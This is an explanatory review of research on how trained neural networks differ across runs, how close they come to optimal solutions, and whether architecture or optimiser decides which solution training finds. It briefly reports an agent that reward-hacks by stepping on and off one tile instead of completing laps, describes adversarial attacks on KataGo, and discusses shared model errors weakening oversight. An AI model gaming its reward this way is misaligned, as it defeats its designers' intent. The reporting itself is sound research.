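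A sum of heuristics can give the right answer very often and still fail on a problem where too few of them apply. The study concerns answers a model gives immediately. A newer model that writes out its working or uses a calculator may solve the same problems differently, so these results are not evidence that current systems are bad at arithmetic.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's forces did not follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula that described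 them, they got a nonsensical one that changed with the sample of solar systems.

This result is weak evidence that training stopped far from its optimum. A planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, and someone who has seen enough of the ellipse can continue it without knowing any masses or forces. Training never required Newton's law, so the network may have been close to the best possible predictor of positions. The result is much stronger evidence that a network can predict very well without learning the law that generated the data.

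The clearest case of a strong system that is far from optimal is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. In its most effective strategy, it got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

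Under rules that exclude draws, one colour can always force a win in Go. A perfect player that took each colour equally often would therefore win at least half of its games against anyone. KataGo won fewer than 3% of its games against an opponent that used a particular attack. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against copies of itself, and those games would rarely have produced the positions that the attack relies on.

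Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, another trained against a series of new attackers, and a network of a different design. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood an opponent newly trained to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encirclement. In these experiments, training on known attacks didn't teach the networks the general rule, though later Go programs may be harder to beat.

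### Small networks that come close

On some tasks, trained networks are almost as good as the best possible method. Garg and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), trained transformers on linear regression. Each example in a prompt paired a list of 20 numbers with a weighted sum of them. The weights in the sum were hidden and were new for every prompt. The network had to predict the sum for another list using only the examples in the prompt, with its own weights fixed.

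The best method here is least squares, the standard way of fitting a line or plane to data. If the examples have no noise, its expected squared error after k examples is 1 − k/20 of its initial value, so it falls to half after 10 examples and to zero after 20. The transformer's error was close to that of least squares, even though every test prompt used hidden weights it had never seen. It had therefore learned a method that works for new problems of this kind. Other experiments show that a network can switch from one regression method to another during training.

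*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested whether small transformers update probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. In one task, each sequence used a new secret code that gave each symbol its own replacement. With twenty symbols, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so a network can't succeed by memorising them. After seeing twelve replacements, an ideal predictor gives each of the remaining eight a probability of 1/8 when the next new symbol appears. In another task, the network had to infer the hidden state of a random process from its outputs. The transformers matched the exact probabilities to within about 0.0001 to 0.001 bits, while simpler networks of the same size were much further off.

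These networks were small and performed only one task, and the researchers could generate as many fresh examples as they needed. The results show that gradient descent can get very close to an optimal predictor under such favourable conditions, but not that a language model updates its probabilities this well about everything in its training text.

### What separates the two groups

The most plausible explanation for the difference is how much the training score depends on learning the complete rule. In the regression task, a network that uses the wrong method loses accuracy on almost every prompt. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so better arithmetic barely lowers a language model's average loss. Predicting orbits doesn't require the force law. KataGo rarely met the dangerous rings when it played against itself, and the coin in the corridor is a similar case.

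No single experiment varied only this factor, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. Least squares is a short calculation, whereas nobody knows how to compute perfect play on a full-sized Go board. Tseng and colleagues' results also suggest that adding some of the missing cases to training isn't enough. Training strongly rewarded their defended programs for recognising encirclement, but the programs still learned defences that new variations could get around.

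A saturated benchmark, on which the best systems score close to the maximum, can't show whether a system is optimal. Like the held-out test in the corridor, it can easily miss rare failures, and a longer version would catch more of them only among questions from the same source. KataGo would have saturated a benchmark of games against human professionals playing normally, but those games would not have revealed the strategy that beat it more than 97% of the time.

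## How much networks trained on the same task differ

The most direct way to measure how much equally good networks differ is to train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and compare the results. Researchers have done this for image classifiers, medical systems and small language models. Repeated runs usually get almost the same score on held-out data, but they can behave very differently on other kinds of input.

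### Equal scores on the usual test

The copies of BERT that Hubinger cites as evidence for high path dependence come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On held-out sentence pairs from the same source, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93% of the sentence pairs on average.

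The researchers then tested the networks on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. In the training data, when the second sentence reuses the words of the first, the first usually implies it. A network can do well on that data by answering "implied" whenever the words overlap, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the networks scored from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. A network that always followed the shortcut would score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

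Most of the networks therefore relied heavily on the shortcut, and some relied on it much less. But this variation was mainly in one of the test's six categories. All 100 networks also got the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out pairs wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy varied much less under some other changes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for brighter photographs and 0.2 for photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

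Differences like these can also arise by chance, because a test contains a limited number of images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The network with the best score on one half did no better than average on the other. He estimated that the networks' accuracy over all images from the same source had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.15 on the test set.

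Jordan found that each network's mistakes were almost independent. For example, 36% of the networks recognised one difficult image and 61% recognised another. If the two were independent, 22% should have recognised both, and 22% did. Independent mistakes average out over a large test. If they were the only cause of variation, the standard deviation of accuracy on 50,000 pixelated photographs would be at most about 0.2 points, so they can't explain the 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues measured.

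After removing this luck from the results of 1,000 larger classifiers, Jordan estimated that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Among 50 such networks, the best and worst would typically differ by more than a point on sketches. He found high variation only on test sets that differed substantially from the training data, and considered the reason unknown.

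| Networks | Runs | Variation on the usual test | Variation on a different kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 100 | Scores from 83.6% to 84.8% | Scores from 0% to 66% on swapped nouns |
| ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | 50 | Standard deviation 0.1 points | 2.4 points on pixelated photographs |
| BiT, a larger classifier (D'Amour and colleagues) | 30 | Standard deviation 0.1 points | 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast |
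| ResNet-18 (Jordan) | 1,000 | Standard deviation 0.034 points | 0.257 points on sketches |

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on these photographs than on the usual test, and the smaller number of photographs didn't easily explain the difference. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the extra variation for three of the four types they checked.

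In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and then trained each version further with 20 seeds. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they tested whether each network rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks, although their scores on the main task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. In a related task, networks from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so the pretraining seed also affected which stereotypes they learned.

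### Capabilities that appear in some runs and not in others

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public comparison for models that generate text. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly stable. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and in both the loss had suddenly spiked during training.

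The runs agreed much less about individual questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from near-random answers to the many questions that are too hard for small models.

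The models agreed more early in training, when kappa reached about 0.7. Other researchers have found that language models at this stage rely mostly on how common each word is, which is nearly the same in any large sample of text. That could explain why the models first agreed more and then diverged as they learned subtler patterns.

Networks with similar average performance can also differ widely in particular skills. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. Single-layer networks never succeeded on the longer numbers, even when they added the shorter ones perfectly. Among networks with enough layers, the share of successful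 runs rose gradually with size.

Variation between training runs can make a gradual trend look sudden. Suppose 40% of networks learn a skill at one size and 60% at the next size up. A developer who trains one network of each size has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the skill requires the larger size, even though 40% of the smaller networks learn it.

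Zhao and colleagues also found two groups of runs when they trained a language model. Pretraining a large model many times was too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, randomised its final layers and trained it further with 80 seeds. The training text mixed news with exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With the same mixture, a model three times as large consistently scored around 25% or above.

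This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because all 80 runs inherited most of their weights from the same model, and the failures came mainly from not answering in the required format. The runs differed in whether they had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which is a much smaller difference than whether they knew the subject.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also studies ten runs at each of the PolyPythias model sizes, and finds that some capabilities appear suddenly and at unpredictable times during training. They appear when a model learns the attention pattern that a task needs, meaning which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. Two runs may therefore differ at the end of training partly because one learned a pattern earlier. This is compatible with the stable averages in PolyPythias, because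 a single skill contributes little to an average over many kinds of question.

### When different weights compute the same thing

Repeated training runs almost always end with very different weights, but different weights don't always mean different behaviour. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons should return its input unchanged. The first neuron's path multiplies the input by a₁ and b₁, the second's multiplies it by a₂ and b₂, and the network adds the results. For an input of 1, the loss is (1 − a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)². One network might use only the first neuron, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero. Another might do the same with the second. The two networks compute the same function, and swapping the neurons in one makes them identical.

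Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function a network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its connections. This is called a permutation symmetry. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings, so two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. The distance between their weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently they behave.

Researchers often check instead whether the loss stays low along a path from one network's weights to the other's. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks in the example, all four weights are 0.5, so the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. This rise in loss is called a barrier. The loss stays at zero along a curved path where a₁ and b₁ both equal √(1 − t) and a₂ and b₂ both equal √t, as t goes from 0 to 1.

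Mode connectivity is the existence of low-loss paths between trained networks. Researchers have found curved paths of this kind between many independently trained networks, so solutions that look isolated may belong to one large connected region. Nobody has fully explained mode connectivity. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports that it is more general and complex than researchers had expected, and that common theories fail to account for it.

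A tiny change to the weights can lead to a straight-line barrier. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with no other randomness. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Wider, shallower networks and a slower start to training also reduced the effect, but didn't eliminate it.

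The barriers could have arisen because the two networks learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the neurons, but the barriers remained. They conclude that the networks probably differ in function, though they can't rule out that a better matching method would remove the barriers. In some of their classifiers, combining the two networks' predictions helped more when their internal activity was less alike, which would make sense if the networks made different mistakes.

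*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a study by Juneja and colleagues that grouped McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies by whether low-loss paths connected them or a barrier separated them. These groups were almost the same as those formed by sorting the copies by how well they handled sentences with overlapping words. Copies that used the word-overlap shortcut were in one region, and copies that relied on grammar were in another.

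Networks within one connected region can also differ greatly. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method for exploring the region around a trained network. The method first finds directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the outputs. It takes a small step in one of these directions, corrects any change in the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent, and repeats. It can also favour directions that make the network's internal activity as different as possible from the original.

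The researchers first tried this on a small network that had to remember the latest value on each of three inputs. Each input had two possible values, so there were eight combinations to store. The original network had a stable state for each combination, where its activity stayed still until a new input arrived. Some of the altered networks gave the same answers without any such stable states. In one, the activity kept drifting but remained within one of eight separate regions. The altered networks didn't all behave the same under new conditions, and one began to lose the stored values when it had to wait longer than in training.

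They also applied the method to an image classifier with 22 million weights. Changing the size of its weights by only 1.3% barely affected its accuracy, but made its internal activity less similar to the original network's than an untrained network's activity is.

In a third experiment, an agent moved around a small track and earned points for entering certain tiles in the clockwise direction. The designers wanted it to complete laps. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on laps directly, and all ten learned to follow the track. They then searched nearby weights for agents that earned about as many points but acted as differently as possible. Three of the ten searches ended at an agent that earned points by stepping on and off a single tile instead of completing laps. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

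These experiments show that very different solutions exist close to a trained network, but not that ordinary training would find them, since the researchers searched for them deliberately. The researchers also compared outputs on only a limited set of inputs, so some of the altered networks may behave differently from the original on other inputs. Repeated ordinary training runs are better evidence of how predictable trained systems are, because they show which solutions training tends to reach.

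### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks trained to do modular addition can differ inside and still give the same answers. Modular addition works like a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how a small transformer added numbers modulo 113.

The network placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. In general, if the numbers are a and b and the modulus is p, the network scores each possible answer c by

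cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The whole number k, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network combined several frequencies to separate the correct answer more clearly from its rivals.

Networks trained with other seeds used the same method with different frequencies. The task favours no frequency over another. If we multiply every number by 3, correct sums remain correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). When the modulus is a prime such as 113, this only relabels the numbers, so frequency 3 is as good as frequency 1. There are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, and the initial weights can easily determine which ones a network uses.

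Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second method. Some networks average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5, the halfway point is in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle again gives 420 degrees. This method has a weakness. If the two numbers are opposite each other, as 3 and 9 are, the halfway point is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The score for an answer c is now

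|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Using several frequencies solves this problem. For example, if a and b are 29 apart and the modulus is 59, the first factor is 0.03 at frequency 1 but almost 1 at frequency 2.

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or initial weights could determine which method it learned from the same data. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of a method in parallel. There are only 3,481 possible sums modulo 59, and a well-trained network using either method can get all of them right, so no unfamiliar sum would distinguish the two. An analyst who wanted only the answers could ignore the difference in method, but it would matter to one who wanted to edit the network or find out how confident it was about each sum.

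### Evidence that networks become more alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks become more similar as they improve. They compared networks' representations, the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same inputs close together, for example if both treat a photograph of a harbour as close to one of a beach. They found that more capable vision models had representations more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, although the two kinds had learned from different data.

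Huh and colleagues propose that these networks are similar because they all model the same world. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, and training favours simple ones, so capable networks should end up with much the same representation. But the similarity between language and vision models reached only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both networks. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

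Huang and colleagues' altered image classifier is evidence against part of this explanation. If the task required a particular representation, they couldn't have changed the classifier's representation so much while keeping its accuracy. They suggest that networks look alike because gradient descent reaches only a narrow subset of the available solutions. Even if the similarity comes from training rather than the task, networks are just as easy to predict from one another, as long as developers keep training them in the same way.

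That preference may be stronger in larger networks. Huang and colleagues found that the weights of larger networks could change in a larger share of directions without affecting the outputs. But in earlier work on recurrent networks, Huang and Rajan found that repeated runs varied less when the networks were larger or the tasks harder. So a larger network may have more possible solutions while training reaches a narrower range of them.

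Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers, so researchers have also compared models' answers directly. This is difficult because accurate models agree simply by being right. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of questions, however differently they work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes. They consider this a risk for developers who use one model to check another, because the checker may share the mistake.

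Kim, Garg and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys, which would cause accurate models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

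### How networks can agree on average and differ on rare inputs

Studies that find similarity between networks tend to use standard benchmarks or ordinary photographs, which resemble the training data. The largest differences between repeated training runs appear instead on inputs that researchers chose because the training data provide little information about them.

In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, two ResNet-50 image classifiers gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs, even though their accuracy was almost identical. They disagreed on 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. For copies of BiT, a more capable network trained on many more images, the figures were 6% and 25%. BiT was more consistent on both sets, but its copies were still about four times as likely to disagree on the unusual photographs as on the ordinary ones. Part of BiT's consistency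 may come from all its copies starting with the same pretrained weights.

Shared data could produce this pattern. When an input resembles many training examples, they push every run towards the same answer, but when it resembles only a few, the initial weights and the order of the training data have more influence. Suppose two networks disagree on half of the inputs that the training data barely cover and on 2% of all others. If the barely covered inputs make up 1% of an ordinary test, the networks disagree on about 2.5% of it. If such inputs make up 40% of those in a new setting, the networks disagree on about 21%.

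Networks from repeated runs can also make the same mistake on unfamiliar inputs, as networks that rely on surgical ink would. The BERT copies, for example, nearly always classified "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers".

### Models that developers train only once

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much repeated runs of the largest current models would differ. Pretraining is so expensive that developers seldom do it twice with the same design and data. The largest set of repeated language-model runs that van der Wal and colleagues listed in 2025 had ten models with 7 billion weights, and its intermediate versions were not public. Their own largest models have 410 million weights.

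The smaller experiments give mixed evidence on whether networks differ less as they get larger. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, larger networks learned a given skill more reliably, so skills that only some small models learn may be learned by all large ones. But a larger model may also be on the verge of learning harder skills, which some training runs could learn and others not. D'Amour and colleagues still found large variation in BiT, and they suggest that underspecification could account for a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

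Longer pretraining can make later training more or less consistent. Kwok and colleagues found that vision models pretrained for longer were less sensitive to small changes during further training. On some language tasks, however, longer pretraining could make versions of BERT and of OLMo, a newer language model, more sensitive.

Repeating only the later stages of training takes much less compute than repeating all of it, and McCoy and colleagues found that it can reveal large differences. But it misses any that come from pretraining, which D'Amour and colleagues found to matter for BERT. Comparing models from different companies can't show whether an unwanted behaviour found in only one of them would appear again if its training were repeated, because the models differ in data and design as well as by chance.

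## What determines which solution training finds

Repeated training runs can produce networks that score equally well but behave differently. According to the volume hypothesis, the architecture mostly determines which kind of solution a run finds, and gradient descent has little influence. Other researchers think the training method or the details of the data matter more. Researchers have run experiments on all three factors, though most used small networks.

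### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to train networks without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) did this with a procedure called Guess & Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network's training loss is below a threshold. On the very simple tasks they tried, the guessed networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

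Peleg and Hein (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. In their experiments, SGD generalised better than guessing, and making the networks wider helped SGD but not guessing. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

Guessing soon takes too many attempts to be practical, which limits what either experiment can show. A classifier that picked between two labels at random would label 32 images correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With ten labels and 30 images, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts. Random networks need fewer because they favour simple functions, but the number still rises steeply. Peleg and Hein therefore used two classes and at most 32 training images.

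Methods from physics can estimate how much weight space each kind of solution fills without guessing weights at random until some fit the data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one to a small network that separated two-dimensional points arranged in spirals. Among the solutions that fitted the training points, those of the kind that filled the most weight space also did very well on new points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then simulated the weights as moving particles and used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume consisted of networks with test scores similar to or better than those of networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one case the advantage over SGD disappeared once the network was wide enough.

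### Counting solutions at three sizes of dataset

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that these results conflicted because the training sets differed in size. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and aimed to estimate the relative number of possible networks with each combination of training and test accuracy. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, which could be set in 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ ways.

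They use the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks through the possible networks. Each step flips a few weights and computes both accuracies again. If the new combination of accuracies is estimated to be rarer than the old one, the walk always moves there. If it is estimated to be twice as common, the walk moves there half the time. Each visit also raises the estimate of how common the current combination is, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk has spent roughly equal time at every combination, the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments to refine the estimates.

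Pakman and colleagues then looked only at networks that got every training image right, and found their most common test accuracy. A network picked at random from this group would very probably have an accuracy close to that. The table compares this figure with the accuracy of gradient-trained networks, giving the lowest and highest results across three network designs.

| Images | Training examples | Random draw | Gradient descent on the whole set | SGD with small batches |
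|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5–30.9% | 55.2–59.5% | 46.2–58.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6–70.5% | 78.8–84.1% | 77.0–83.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 72.9–77.1% | 85.5–89.0% | 80.0–87.3% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7–33.4% | 53.6–61.2% | 49.9–59.0% |
| Clothing | 300 | 61.5–62.1% | 72.8–77.5% | 67.6–76.9% |
| Clothing | 600 | 65.6–68.1% | 71.0–79.6% | 72.4–79.8% |

With 30 training images, gradient training beat a random draw by 17 to 30 percentage points, depending on the design, the images and the batch size. With 600, the gap was 5 to 14 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Test accuracy also varied less among the fitting networks with more training images, so a typical solution became easier to predict.

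The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the advantage of small-batch SGD grew slightly in three of the six combinations of design and dataset, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Whether the gap narrows also depends on how it is measured. For the smallest network on handwritten digits, a random draw made 1.7 times as many errors as whole-set gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiments are therefore good evidence that random solutions improve greatly with more data, but weaker evidence that they eventually match the solutions found by gradient descent.

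The networks were also unusual because each weight was either +1 or −1, whereas ordinary weights can take any value in a range. Gradient descent can't adjust such two-valued weights without a workaround. The workaround used Adam in both gradient-trained columns, so neither column shows results for plain SGD. Even with 600 images, some of the estimates took hundreds of hours of computing.

None of these experiments tested inputs unlike the training images. If the training method has more influence on the solution when data are scarce, it could matter a great deal under distribution shift, because even an enormous training set may contain few examples relevant to an unfamiliar input.

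Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as its weights, so saying that generalising solutions fill more space can come close to restating the result. They think the more basic fact is that architectures give simple functions more space, which helps when the right answer is simple.

### Why a random solution can work at all

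Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result of this kind for networks with ordinary weights. They consider a network with W neurons in each of D layers, drawn at random from all the weight settings that fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. Suppose a smaller network, with w neurons in each of d layers, would be enough to explain the data. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network misses the tolerance is at most about

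wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

Doubling the width W therefore doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee, even though it roughly quadruples the number of weights. This is because a large network can contain the small one in a vast number of ways, with some neurons computing what the small network computes and the others set so that they don't interfere. Together, these settings fill far more of the space of possible weights than the settings that fit the examples but fail elsewhere.

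The theorem also covers wrong labels, which the random network has to reproduce. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error on new inputs can be kept to roughly Wε. This guarantee is weak for wide networks. With 1% of labels wrong and W = 100, the limit is about 100%, which any network would meet. Madhow and Wang also point out that nobody could run this learning method in practice. Their result shows that good generalisation doesn't require a sophisticated optimiser, but gradient descent may still reach different solutions from a random draw.

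### Measuring the space around one solution

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume of weight space around a single trained solution in which the network's outputs stay nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights and measure how far they can move in many random directions before the outputs change by more than a small amount. They then combine these distances to estimate the volume. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate the chance of drawing an equivalent network at random to be one in 10^(360 million).

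Scherlis and Belrose used the method to compare good and bad solutions. Earlier estimates by Goldstein's group, on small networks, had found less space around solutions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. When Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights and rewarded it for failing on some held-out examples, they also found less space around it than around a normally trained one. For much of training, there had been more. This reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the network's performance on held-out images started to diverge strongly from its performance on the examples it was rewarded for getting wrong.

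This supports the volume hypothesis, with some reservations. In so many dimensions, small errors in a region's width greatly change its estimated volume. If a region around a network with 3.4 million weights were 1% narrower in every direction, its volume would shrink by a factor of about 10^14,800. The simplest estimate is also far too low because it samples directions at random, which tends to miss the few in which the weights can move furthest. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often, but they don't know how close they get to the true volume. Comparing the volumes around two solutions also doesn't show the total volume for each kind of solution. Bad solutions could each have little space around them and still fill more space in total if there were enough of them.

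The volume hypothesis also assumes that training ends up in regions with probability roughly proportional to their size. In the strongest version, training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior, which Scherlis and Belrose think is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version in which the chance of ending in a particular low-loss region depends on its volume, but the position within the region can depend on the optimiser.

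Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to describe the difference mathematically by modelling late training as a particle diffusing through a porous material such as rock. Some regions are hard to reach or leave, so the particle doesn't visit each one as often as its size would suggest. They derive that SGD should settle into a distorted form of the Bayesian posterior, and that raising SGD's probabilities to a suitable power and rescaling them should undo the distortion. For example, if SGD ends in three groups of solutions 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, taking square roots and rescaling gives about 59%, 26% and 15%. In their theory, the power depends on how freely training moves through the region and on the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly near-optimal volume shrinks as the margin tightens.

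Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this by training many small networks to separate points arranged in two crescents. SGD favoured one group of solutions more strongly than an approximate Bayesian sampler did, but the corrected probabilities matched the sampler's almost exactly. This match is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because they chose a length scale in the correction by checking how well different values fitted SGD's results. The theory also assumes large batches and a run that settles into a steady state, and it doesn't cover Adam.

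### How the training method changes the solution

A simple case shows that the optimiser can determine which perfect solution training finds. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a times the first input plus b times the second. The only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and correct output 5, so any pair of weights with 2a + b = 5 gives zero loss. Both weights start at 0.01, and the steps are small.

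| Update rule | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Adam | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Each step multiplied by the weight's current size | 2.42 | 0.16 |

Gradient descent moves a twice as fast as b because the loss is twice as steep in that direction. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, so both weights move equally. Under the third rule, a weight that is already larger moves even faster, so b stays close to zero. All three models fit the training example exactly, but given the inputs 0 and 1, they return 1.00, 1.67 and 0.16.

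Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that real networks behave similarly, and that developers focus too much on how fast an optimiser lowers the loss and too little on which solution it reaches. One of their proposals is a rule like the third one in the table, which produces networks with many weights near zero. Developers can delete those weights with little effect on performance. The rule slows training, but that may be acceptable to someone who wants a smaller network.

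They also compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam that slightly shrinks the weights at every step) and Shampoo, which takes into account how changes to different weights interact. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in three versions of the task, one after another, each with the pixels rearranged differently. All three optimisers started from the same weights, and training on each version stopped at its lowest test error. The networks trained with Shampoo did best across the three versions because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. In a second experiment, they trained a network on two digits at a time. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair by the end, while with Shampoo it also kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

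Pascanu and colleagues describe these small demonstrations as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. They also acknowledge that expressing the network's weights differently can often have the same effect as changing the optimiser. For example, if a network uses the square of each stored number as its weight, plain gradient descent on the stored numbers moves large weights faster than small ones. Because the same preference can be built into either the architecture or the optimiser, it is harder to say which is responsible for a solution.

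*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) gives evidence that AdamW's solutions differ from typical ones. It compares networks trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic with networks sampled according to how much weight space they fill. Both kinds had learned the task, but after they also memorised some noisy data, the sampled networks still solved about 95% of the original test problems and the AdamW networks about 75%. This large difference in how easily further training damaged them could not be predicted from their original test scores. Earlier work with the optimiser L-BFGS had shown that the training method affects how low the loss gets. Here, the methods found different solutions even though both succeeded.

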